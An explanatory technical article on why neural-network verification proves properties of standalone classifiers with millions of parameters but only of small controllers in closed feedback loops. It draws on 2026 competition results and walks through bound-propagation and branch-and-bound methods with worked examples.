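# Why verifying a neural network alone scales further than verifying it in a feedback loop

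## Checking a network alone and checking it in a feedback loop

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a neural network meets a requirement on every input in a given set. Testing cannot show this, because the set usually contains infinitely many inputs and only some of them can be tested. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) divides the field's problems into two kinds. Open-loop verification checks the network alone, typically to prove that an image classifier keeps its answer when a certain amount of noise is added to the picture. Closed-loop verification checks how the network and a physical system it steers, such as a car or a drone, behave together over time.

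Verification has progressed much further for networks alone than for networks in a feedback loop. Verifiers can prove properties of standalone image classifiers with millions of parameters. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that no controller in their competition's closed-loop benchmarks has more than a thousand neurons.

### The network and the open-loop query

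A feedforward network computes a function through a chain of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. A common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In symbols, layer i computes zᵢ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where Wᵢ holds the weights, bᵢ holds the biases and σ is the activation function. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and verification treats them as constants. A network can have far more parameters than neurons. For example, a layer of 64 neurons that reads 64 numbers has 4,096 weights and 64 biases, for a total of 4,160 parameters.

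Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the open-loop problem in one line. Given a network N, an input set X and an output set Y, show that

for every x in X, N(x) lies in Y.

A question of this form is called a query. The standard example is local robustness, which involves a classifier that scores each label, an image x₀ with correct label k, and a tolerance ε. X is the set of images whose pixel values all lie within ε of those of x₀, and Y is the set of score lists in which label k scores higher than every other label. If the statement holds, changing each pixel of x₀ by at most ε cannot alter the classification.

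Even a tiny ε gives a large set of inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one benchmark with ε = 1/255, which is a single brightness level in an ordinary image file. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. If each number could only fall one level, stay the same or rise one level, there would be about 3 to the power 3,072 images to test, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

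### The plant, the controller and the control step

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and an equation x′ = f(x, u) gives the rate at which the state changes under an action u. The controller is a network π that reads the state at regular intervals and computes the action u = π(x), which stays constant until the next reading. Each cycle is called a control step.

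A navigation benchmark from Sasaki and colleagues' competition makes a convenient example. A robot has a position (p, q), a heading θ and a speed v, with the equations

p′ = v cos θ, q′ = v sin θ, θ′ = u₁, v′ = u₂.

Its controller has two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and chooses a new action every 0.2 seconds. The property must hold for every starting state in the initial set, where p and q each range from 2.9 to 3.1 and the robot is at rest. An obstacle fills the square where both coordinates lie between 1 and 2. The robot must stay out of that square for the full horizon of six seconds (T = 30 control steps), including between readings, and must end with both coordinates between −0.5 and 0.5.

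Staying out of the obstacle is an "avoid" specification, and arriving at the goal is a "reach" specification. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines both for a system that moves in discrete steps. Avoid means that no trajectory from the initial set is in an unsafe state at any step from 0 to T. Reach means that every trajectory from the initial set is in the goal set at some step no later than T, though different trajectories may arrive at different steps. The navigation benchmark is stricter because it fixes the moment of arrival.

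Changing the length of the control step can change whether a network meets its specification. One competing tool, immrax, cannot model an action that stays constant between readings, so it treats the controller as reacting continuously. On a single-pendulum benchmark with a control step of 0.05 seconds, the other three tools proved that the network meets the specification. With continuous feedback, the same network violates it, because immrax found a starting state from which the pendulum does not enter the safe range in time.

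In discrete time, f gives the next state directly: xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). Putting the controller in place of u yields the closed-loop map

g(x) = f(x, π(x)).

From a starting state x₀ the system moves to g(x₀), and then to g(g(x₀)) = f(g(x₀), π(g(x₀))). This second step applies the controller again, to a state that the first application helped to produce. Answering a question about step T therefore requires analyzing g composed with itself T times. For the robot's final position, that means analyzing thirty copies of the controller with the equations of motion between them.

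### Boxes, zonotopes and over-approximation

Verifiers can't follow infinitely many trajectories one by one, so they calculate with sets. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time, starting from anywhere in the initial set. Computing it exactly is rarely practical. A ReLU network bends its input set wherever a neuron switches between zero and positive output, and Kochdumper and colleagues give a worst case of 2ᵛ separate convex pieces for a network with v neurons. For the robot's 128 hidden neurons, that is about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pieces after one pass through the controller. Real networks produce far fewer, but the number can still grow too fast for exact computation to be useful.

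Most tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every true value and usually others too. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes the usual closed-loop procedure as propagating an over-approximation of the reachable set forward in time and checking whether it intersects the unsafe set.

The simplest shape for the purpose is a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, with no link between them. In two dimensions it is an upright rectangle. A zonotope is more flexible. It contains every point that can be reached by starting from a centre c and adding arrows r₁, r₂ and so on, called generators, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives the example of the unit square, which has centre (0.5, 0.5) and generators (0.5, 0)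 and (0, 0.5). Changing the generators to (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, −0.1) while keeping the centre gives a narrow band along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. This zonotope represents the link between the two coordinates, which rise and fall together along the band. The smallest box around the band runs from −0.1 to 1.1 in both directions and has 3.6 times the area, with nearly all of the excess in the top-left and bottom-right corners.

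Zonotopes suit neural networks because the linear part of a layer turns one zonotope into another without error. The ReLU that follows is also exact for a neuron whose input stays on one side of zero throughout the set. If the input can take either sign, the zonotope has to grow to cover both cases.

### Proved, refuted or unknown

Suppose the diagonal band is the true reachable set and an obstacle sits in the bottom-right corner of the box. No trajectory hits the obstacle, but a tool that keeps only the box cannot rule out a collision, because the box and the obstacle overlap.

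This is why a verifier needs three verdicts. "Proved" means that the property holds for the whole set. "Refuted" means that the tool has a counterexample, a single input or starting state that violates the property. "Unknown" covers everything else, including a run that hits its time limit. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verdict is "proved". By Liu and colleagues' definition, it is complete if it never returns "unknown" and every property it reports as violated is actually violated. Over-approximation preserves soundness, because if the larger set avoids the obstacle, so does the true reachable set inside it, but it sacrifices completeness. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) mentions "stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations", though it adds that the approach works well in practice.

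An "unknown" therefore reflects the limits of the calculation, and the system may still be safe. In the 2026 closed-loop results, the tool CORA returned "unknown" on one double-pendulum controller after 5.6 seconds, while CROWN-Reach proved the specification in 67 seconds and JuliaReach in 825. On a quadrotor, JuliaReach returned "unknown", while CORA and CROWN-Reach both found proofs. Sasaki and colleagues report that simulations had suggested the quadrotor controller was correct, but JuliaReach was precise enough to prove it only for an initial set a hundredth as wide in each direction. A second double-pendulum controller does violate its specification, and each of the three tools needed only one violating trajectory to show this.

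For a ReLU network alone, a slower but complete method could in principle remove the unknowns. Deciding whether an allowed input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe both sets, so complete algorithms exist, although their running time may grow exponentially. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a feedback loop with no time limit ever reaches a target set. In the proof, the plant only copies the controller's output into the state, and the network carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine, a minimal model of a computer, at each step. Running the loop therefore runs a program, so an algorithm for the reachability problem would also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

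That theorem applies only when the number of steps is unlimited. If the horizon is fixed and the plant is piecewise linear, the whole loop is a longer ReLU network, so a complete method exists. Every benchmark in the 2026 closed-loop competition has a fixed horizon, so this kind of undecidability does not explain why the controllers there are so small.

### The two competitions

Much of the evidence on what verifiers can do comes from two annual events. One is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which consists mostly of open-loop queries. Each tool receives a network, a condition on the input, a condition on the output and a time limit, and must run without human help on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets none for answering "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

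VNN-COMP's query language was long designed for a network that runs once. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version allowed only one network, with one input and one output. To check a property that involved the same network several times, users first had to merge the copies into a single model, and solvers then could not share bounds between the copies. The new version, which VNN-COMP began to use in 2026, removes this restriction. A few VNN-COMP benchmarks do come from control problems, with the plant already built into the network, but these concern a condition on a single step.

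ARCH-COMP AINNCS is a friendly competition for verifying plants in closed loop with neural controllers. Each tool receives the plant's equations, a trained controller, the length of the control step, an initial set and a specification over a period of time. In 2026, four tools attempted twelve benchmarks. The organisers do not rank the tools. Developers may adjust their tool's settings for each benchmark, so the results show how a tool performs with expert tuning more than how it performs without it. Sasaki and colleagues describe their competition as complementary to VNN-COMP.

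On paper, feedback loops don't seem to need a separate kind of verifier, because modern open-loop verifiers accept any computation graph. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) defines a computation graph as a finite graph without cycles in which each node performs an elementary operation such as an addition, a multiplication or a ReLU. The paper's verifier, α,β-CROWN, won VNN-COMP in 2026 and also handles sines and cosines. The closed-loop map g is a computation graph, and so is g composed with itself thirty times. The composed graph would not be especially large, since thirty copies of the robot's controller hold about 138,000 weights and biases, a thousandth of the 138 million parameters in VGG-16, an image classifier used as a VNN-COMP benchmark.

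Yet CORA needed 412 seconds to prove that the navigation robot's conventionally trained controller was safe, and JuliaReach could not prove it. The α,β-CROWN team built a separate tool, CROWN-Reach, for problems of this type. If the unrolled loop is just a small computation graph, why can't a verifier that handles much larger graphs handle it?

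## The network sizes each kind of verification reaches

The largest network in the 2026 open-loop competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. In the closed-loop competition, the largest controller with a published architecture docks a spacecraft and has about 67,600 parameters, roughly 2,000 times fewer. The tool α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its VGG-16 queries, but no tool proved the full specification for the docking controller.

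The table gives both the size of each network and its verification results, because a network's presence in a competition shows only that somebody proposed it as a benchmark. The open-loop rows combine the sizes that Ladner and colleagues list with the verdicts of α,β-CROWN alone. In the closed-loop rows, which come from Sasaki and colleagues, a verdict from any one tool except immrax counts if it covers the full initial set. Immrax is excluded because it replaces the control steps with continuous feedback.

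| Setting | Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Open loop | Image generators, some with vision transformers | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Open loop | Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Open loop | TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
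| Open loop | CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Open loop | Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Open loop | ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Closed loop | Spacecraft docking | 67,586 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Closed loop | Quadrotor | 9,347 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed loop | Attitude control of a rigid body | 8,963 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
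| Closed loop | Navigation robot (two controllers) | 4,610 each | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed loop | Unicycle model of a car | 3,502 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed loop | VerticalCAS (aircraft collision avoidance, nine networks) | 1,949 each | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Closed loop | Adaptive cruise control | 1,821 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed loop | TORA, a cart steadied by a rotating weight (two of three controllers) | 961 each | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

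One open-loop benchmark, a cut-down YOLOv2 object detector, has no usable size. Ladner and colleagues list it with 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs, but it contains only one network, whose input is a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers. The entry is probably a copying error, because the same input range appears for NN4Sys, a set of networks for databases and video streaming. The TinyImageNet input size is also uncertain. The listed 9,408 numbers would fit a colour image of 56 by 56 pixels, but the benchmark's description gives 64 by 64.

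### Counting a controller's parameters

Sasaki and colleagues describe controllers by their layers, so adding up each layer's weights and biases gives the parameter counts. The docking controller has four inputs, two hidden layers of 256 neurons each and two outputs. Its first hidden layer has 4 × 256 + 256 = 1,280 parameters, its second has 256 × 256 + 256 = 65,792, and its output layer has 256 × 2 + 2 = 514. The total is 67,586, not counting some fixed scaling before and after the network.

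The competition report gives no layer widths for six other controllers: TORA's third controller, the airplane, the cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart) and the three pendulum controllers. They can't change the comparison much, because the thousand-neuron limit applies to them too, and none of them has more than five hidden layers, 12 inputs or six outputs. Within those limits, a fully connected network has the most parameters, about 260,000, when it has two hidden layers of about 500 neurons each. VGG-16 has some 530 times as many.

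### What the open-loop tools proved

VGG-16 reads a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers. All 18 queries concern this network, but they use different images and allow anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 values to change at once. α,β-CROWN proved several of the queries in about nine seconds each. Vibecheck, a verifier that a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding tool, proved 16, and the tools PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

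These are the largest networks with proofs in either competition, but it is hard to say how strong the proofs are. Ladner and colleagues do not state how far each value may change. A proof that no change to one pixel affects the answer is also much weaker than a proof about the whole image, but both earn ten points.

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks are more informative because they have more queries and exclude easy ones. Both use ResNets, image classifiers in which shortcut connections carry data past some layers. The CIFAR-100 benchmark has two ResNets that sort small photographs into 100 categories. It uses 100 images per network and allows 100 seconds per query. The designers discarded every image for which basic bound propagation gave a proof. They kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch tools that wrongly report proofs.

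Of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries that remained, α,β-CROWN proved 127, refuted 33 and left 40 undecided. TinyImageNet has 200 categories, and its benchmark tests one ResNet on 200 images after similar filtering. α,β-CROWN proved 139 of these queries and refuted 38. Vibecheck found a counterexample for one of the 23 remaining queries, and no tool decided the other 22. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds without splitting into cases, proved none of the 400 queries in the two benchmarks.

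Success rates like these depend heavily on the choice of queries. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, only 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out, or 5%. Kaulen then built a benchmark of 60 queries from the same networks, deliberately including 18 that had timed out and 18 that had taken more than 100 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the 60 and refuted 11, leaving 37% undecided.

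Vision transformers are harder to verify for their size. They cut an image into patches and use an operation called attention to combine information from different patches. To make verification feasible, the benchmark's designers shrank the two networks to two or three layers with three attention heads each. The models correctly classify only about 60% of images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Each colour value may change by up to 1/255. The designers removed images for which basic bounds gave a proof and images for which they found a counterexample. Of the 200 queries left, α,β-CROWN proved 123, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70.

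The 123 proofs from α,β-CROWN are a safer figure than the result from a tool called ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 and received full points from the competition. The filtering removed the images most likely to expose a false proof, so an error would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks and decided only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries.

The competition includes some large networks for which no tool proved any query. The traffic-sign classifiers have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, nearly all restricted to the values +1 and −1, and α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of their 45 queries. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace has 1.2 million inputs, about eight times as many as VGG-16, and all six of its queries ended in counterexamples. Running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample, so refuting a query on a large network is no evidence that a tool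 could prove one on a network that size.

### What the closed-loop tools proved

The twelve closed-loop benchmarks contain 23 separate specifications. Together, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved 14 and refuted 7 for the full initial set, leaving only docking and the cart-pole undecided. Their combined success rate of 91% is close to the 94% that α,β-CROWN achieved on the 3,373 queries in VNN-COMP's main track. The rates are probably similar, despite the very different network sizes, because people in both fields propose benchmarks that current tools can nearly solve.

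Which controller is the largest to have been verified depends on whether size is measured in parameters or neurons. Among those with published layer widths, the quadrotor's has the most parameters, 9,347, in three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. CORA proved the quadrotor's specification in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes. The unicycle's controller has only 3,502 parameters, but its single hidden layer has 500 neurons, 2.6 times as many as the quadrotor's three combined. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each proved the unicycle's specification in 7 to 11 seconds.

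The airplane's controller has 12 inputs and six outputs, but it doesn't count among the proofs because all three tools showed with a single trajectory that it violates the specification. No proved benchmark has a plant that takes more than three control signals. The VerticalCAS specification covers every acceleration a pilot might choose in response to the network's advice, but the tools analysed it with fixed rules for choosing one. The three VerticalCAS proofs in the table hold only under those rules.

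The thousand-neuron limit comes from the benchmarks, and the tools may be able to verify larger controllers. Nobody entered a larger one, so the results don't show whether the tools would fail on it. CROWN-Reach's developers write that the bound propagation they use for controllers can scale to very large networks. The organisers reused all twelve benchmarks from 2025 because several remain unsolved, and they hope to include larger networks in future. The open-loop competition has kept growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 benchmarks and seven ranked tools. A year later, there were 30 benchmarks and 13 tools.

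Still, the existing controllers are hard enough to verify that some specifications remain unproved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to docking's nonlinear safety condition and the cart-pole's very frequent control steps.

### Parameters and neurons

Counting parameters and counting neurons can give very different measures of a network's size. VGG-16 is a convolutional network, so it slides small filters across the image and reuses the same weights at every position. Its first layer has 64 filters with only 1,792 parameters in total, but it contains 3.2 million neurons because the network applies each filter at 224 by 224 positions. A much later layer has only 4,096 neurons but 103 million parameters, about three quarters of the network's total.

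VGG-16 has about 13.6 million ReLU neurons. It has about 15,000 times as many parameters and 71,000 times as many neurons as the quadrotor controller. Neither ratio is the single correct comparison, because the number of parameters determines how much arithmetic and memory one pass through a fully connected network takes, while the number of neurons matters more for precision. A verifier may have to approximate each ReLU that can switch between zero and positive output, or split it into cases.

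Other pairs of networks give far smaller ratios. The vision transformers have about eight times as many parameters as the quadrotor controller and about as many as the docking controller. So both kinds of verification are already difficult at around 70,000 parameters when the standalone network is a transformer. The benchmark's designers explain that transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than simple feedforward networks. That helps explain why α,β-CROWN proved a smaller share of queries on them than on ResNets about fifty times larger, although the two sets of queries went through different filters.

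ACAS Xu and VerticalCAS are a closer match, since both advise pilots on avoiding another aircraft. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and about 13,300 parameters, while each VerticalCAS network has 100 neurons and 1,949 parameters. The open-loop network, ACAS Xu, has only three times as many neurons and about seven times as many parameters.

### How many inputs vary

The two-level lattice networks show that a large parameter count doesn't always make a network hard to verify. The largest has 67 million parameters, nearly half as many as VGG-16, but it takes only two numbers as input. Many of its weights are zero because the designers rewrote a branching network as an ordinary fully connected one so that more tools could process it. α,β-CROWN decided all 32 queries, even though each input could range from −2 to 2.

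SobolBox, which treats a network as a black box, also gave the right answer on all 32. It tries many inputs spread across the allowed range and then searches for the largest and smallest outputs. The search may miss a violation, so it doesn't prove that a property holds, but it can cover the range densely when a network has only two inputs. It made two wrong claims on the image generators, which have five inputs. On Metaroom, a set of classifiers for indoor images with 5,376 inputs, it decided only four of 100 queries, all by finding counterexamples.

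The image generators are a smaller achievement than their size suggests, for a similar reason. Each benchmark network joins a generator, which draws a picture of the road ahead, to a second network that estimates the distance to the vehicle in the picture. The combination has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs: the requested distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. Every picture it can draw in a given query therefore comes from a five-dimensional set, although the network computes thousands of pixel values along the way.

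Networks verified in a closed loop usually have few inputs. The quadrotor controller takes 12 inputs, six of which start at exactly zero. The navigation robot starts with a fixed heading and speed, so only its two coordinates vary at first. VGG-16 has 12,500 times as many inputs as the quadrotor controller, and all of them can vary when the whole image can change. When only one pixel can change, at most three colour values vary, fewer than in the quadrotor's initial set.

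### How wide the input set is

How far each input can move also matters, not only how many inputs vary. In the transformer queries, a colour value can vary over less than 1% of its full range. Such a small perturbation makes verification easier because most neurons then stay on one side of zero. Metaroom's input sets are narrower still. Its classifiers have up to 7.4 million parameters, and its queries cover the images a camera produces as it moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre or by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 queries and refuted 6. These proofs cover large networks, but a robot's camera moves much further in ordinary use than the queries allow.

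Closed-loop initial sets vary too much in size for a single comparison. Each starting value in the attitude-control benchmark has a range of only 0.01. The docking spacecraft's two position coordinates can each start anywhere from 70 to 106, and each component of its velocity anywhere from −0.28 to 0.28. These ranges share no common scale with the brightness of a pixel.

Changing the width of the starting ranges for a single system allows a fair comparison, and it can determine whether a proof succeeds. CORA proved the cart-pole specification after its developers shrank every starting range to 40% of the original. JuliaReach could not prove the docking specification as written, but it succeeded in about seven seconds once its developers halved the range of starting velocities. The docking controller had 67,586 parameters both times, seven times as many as the quadrotor's.

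## How one query on a large network is answered

α,β-CROWN answers a query in up to three stages, which Li and colleagues describe. The tool first looks for a counterexample by adjusting trial inputs, step by step, in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. This search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). If it finds nothing, the tool bounds the output over the whole input set. If that bound is too loose to settle the query, the tool splits the query into smaller cases and bounds each of them. This last stage is branch-and-bound.

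Each bound is on a single number. To prove that a classifier always scores label k above label j, the tool shows that F(x), the score of k minus the score of j, stays above zero for every allowed input x. For a classifier with ten labels, the tool must check nine such differences, one for each label other than k.

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how the bounds work:

y = ReLU(x + 0.5) + ReLU(−x + 0.5), for x from −1 to 1.

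When x is between −0.5 and 0.5, neither ReLU changes its input, so the x terms cancel and y is 1. Outside that interval, one neuron outputs zero and the other keeps rising, until y reaches 1.5 at x = −1 and x = 1. The true range of y is therefore 1 to 1.5.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), gives every neuron a lower and an upper limit and passes these limits forward through the layers. It computes the lowest possible weighted sum by multiplying positive weights by lower limits and negative weights by upper limits. It swaps the limits to compute the highest possible sum.

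In the example, x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and so does −x + 0.5. After the ReLU, each lies between 0 and 1.5. Adding the two gives a range of 0 to 3 for y.

This range is correct but much too wide. For y to reach 3, x would have to be 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second. IBP treats the two neurons as if they varied independently, although both read the same x. This is an instance of the dependency problem. IBP is very fast because it needs little more than matrix multiplications. But *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a comparison of training methods, notes that its error grows exponentially with the depth of the network.

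### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps x in the calculation. One version, CROWN, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For a stable neuron, whose input z stays on one side of zero, both lines match the ReLU. A neuron is unstable if the lower limit l of its input is negative and the upper limit u is positive. Its upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. Its lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

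Both neurons in the example are unstable, with l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, so the upper line for each is 0.75(z + 0.5). Putting x back in and adding the two upper lines gives

y ≤ 0.75(x + 1) + 0.75(−x + 1) = 1.5.

With α = 1, the two lower lines give

y ≥ (x + 0.5) + (−x + 0.5) = 1.

The x terms cancel both times, so the linear bounds give the exact range, 1 to 1.5.

A smaller input set makes the calculation easier still. If x varies from −0.5 to 0.5, neither neuron's input can be negative, so both neurons are stable. The linear calculation then gives y = 1 without approximation, while IBP still gives 0 to 2.

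For a deeper network, CROWN works backward from the output. It starts with F as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To find a lower bound, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its upper line. What remains is a linear expression in the inputs of those ReLUs. These are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so the tool substitutes the sums and repeats the process until only the network's inputs x₁ to xₙ remain:

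F(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b.

If the input set is a box, the tool can find the lowest value of the right-hand side directly by taking the lower limit of each input with a positive coefficient and the upper limit of each input with a negative one. If that value is above zero, the property holds.

Li and colleagues compare the amount of computation in one such pass to that in computing a gradient, the basic operation of training. But the pass needs limits l and u for every hidden neuron beforehand. The most precise way they describe to find them is to treat each hidden neuron as an output and run the same backward calculation from there. Doing this for each of L layers takes roughly L²/2 layer-by-layer steps, so doubling the depth multiplies the computation by about four. CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation, finds the hidden limits with intervals and uses linear bounds only for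 the final output.

### Tuned slopes

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a correct lower bound, but some values give much tighter bounds than others. In the example, setting α to 0 for both neurons loosens the lower bound on y from 1 to 0. Setting it to 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second gives y ≥ x + 0.5, which is looser still because it falls to −0.5 at x = −1. The best α for one neuron therefore depends on the values chosen for the others.

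α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced, adjusts all the slopes together to raise the lower bound. It does this with gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights. If both neurons in the example use the same α, the lower bound on y equals α, so the steps push it up to 1. The tool can stop at any point because every intermediate setting is also sound.

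Earlier complete verifiers usually used a linear-programming solver for this task, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear quantity under a list of linear inequalities. The solver can use both lower limits for each ReLU, 0 and z, at the same time, whereas CROWN has to choose one line. Xu and colleagues explain that CROWN with the best slopes still gives the same bound as the solver if both start from the same limits on the hidden neurons. α-CROWN can also improve those limits by tuning the slopes used to compute them, so its final bound is sometimes tighter than the solver's.

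### Branch-and-bound

Tuned slopes settle the small example, but on a large network the best linear bound often remains too loose. Branch-and-bound then divides the query into cases. The effect is easy to see in the example if α stays fixed at 0 and the property to prove is y > 0.9:

1. For x from −1 to 1, both neurons are unstable. The lower bound is 0, which is too low.
2. Splitting the range at x = 0 leaves one unstable neuron in each half. The lower bound rises to 0.5 in both.
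3. Splitting each half again leaves no unstable neurons. The lower bound is 1 in all four quarters, so the property holds.

Li and colleagues describe two ways to choose which input to split. The tool can pick the input with the widest range, or the one whose range multiplied by the size of its coefficient aᵢ is largest. The second rule favours inputs that affect the bound most.

Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu aircraft network gives 32 boxes, but doing the same to the 3,072 inputs of a small colour photograph would give 2^3072. For image classifiers, tools usually split unstable neurons instead. Each split creates one case where the neuron's input is at least zero and another where it is negative, and the ReLU is linear in both. The tool favours neurons whose splitting is expected to improve the bound most, and it stops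 splitting a case once its bound is good enough.

SuperSimple uses CROWN and α-CROWN but never splits, so its results give an idea of how much bounds can prove by themselves. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, it proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982, according to Ladner and colleagues. This difference overstates the benefit of splitting because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU, and several image benchmarks exclude the queries that simple bounds can prove.

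### Split constraints

Splitting on a neuron restricts the input range, but CROWN's linear bounds don't take that restriction into account. Suppose the tool splits on the first neuron of the example and considers the case where that neuron's input is negative, so x is below −0.5. The neuron outputs zero, leaving y = ReLU(−x + 0.5), which must be above 1. But CROWN still computes the minimum over the original range, −1 to 1, where its best lower bound is 0.

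Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by adding a term for each split. In the case above, the term is β(x + 0.5), where β is zero or any positive number. Because x + 0.5 is negative throughout this case, the term can only lower the expression, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With α = 1 and β = 1, it becomes

y ≥ (−x + 0.5) + (x + 0.5) = 1.

The bound has risen from 0 to 1, although the tool still minimises over the original range. When a case requires the neuron's input to be at least zero, the tool subtracts the term instead of adding it. It tunes every β using the same gradient steps that it uses to tune the slopes.

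The tool can use the same terms to detect cases that contain no inputs. The two neurons in the example can't both have negative inputs, because x would have to be below −0.5 and above 0.5. If the tool assumes both and gives both terms the same β, they add up to β(x + 0.5) + β(−x + 0.5) = β. The lower bound on y then grows without limit as β increases, which is impossible for a real output, so the tool can discard the case. Xu and colleagues' earlier version had to call a linear-programming solver to detect such contradictions.

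Once the tool has split every unstable neuron, each remaining case is linear and the bounds can decide it, so the method is complete if it has enough time. Xu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 30 times over a basic verifier that used branch-and-bound with linear programming. Wang and colleagues reported speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude over verifiers of that type.

### Many cases at once

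Much of this speed comes from graphics processors (GPUs), which perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and the cases in branch-and-bound are independent of one another. α,β-CROWN can therefore bound tens of thousands of cases together, according to Li and colleagues. Linear-programming solvers are much harder to run in parallel.

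Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best performers in 2026, as in 2025, used linear bound propagation on a GPU inside a branch-and-bound framework. The leading tools still differ in their details. PyRAT, in third place, uses several kinds of zonotope and splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ones. Its team switched from a machine without a GPU in 2025 to one with a GPU in 2026. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, adds techniques from solvers for logical formulas.

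Vibecheck, the runner-up, also tunes slopes in the style of α-CROWN and splits cases on a GPU. These methods were already published and could be copied, so the similarity isn't strong evidence that separate teams arrive at the same design independently. nnenum ran without a GPU and placed eleventh, but this doesn't prove that the hardware was decisive, since nnenum entered only about half of the main track's 24 benchmarks.

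Developers also try to reduce the number of cases. Kaulen and colleagues describe Clip-and-Verify, a 2025 addition to α,β-CROWN that removes parts of a case that the bounds have already shown to be safe. Clip-and-Verify more than halved both the problem size and the running time when the tool checked neural networks that serve as stability proofs for controllers.

### Unstable neurons

The size of a network mainly determines how much computation one bound takes, while the number of unstable neurons determines how many bounds may be necessary. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) write in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 are unstable, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

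A small input set keeps most neurons stable, because only neurons whose input is already close to zero can change sign. The single-pixel queries on VGG-16 are an extreme case. Each of the network's 64 first-layer filters covers three by three pixels, so changing one pixel affects at most nine positions per filter, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons (about 0.02%). The affected area grows in later layers, but the tool starts with an almost entirely fixed network.

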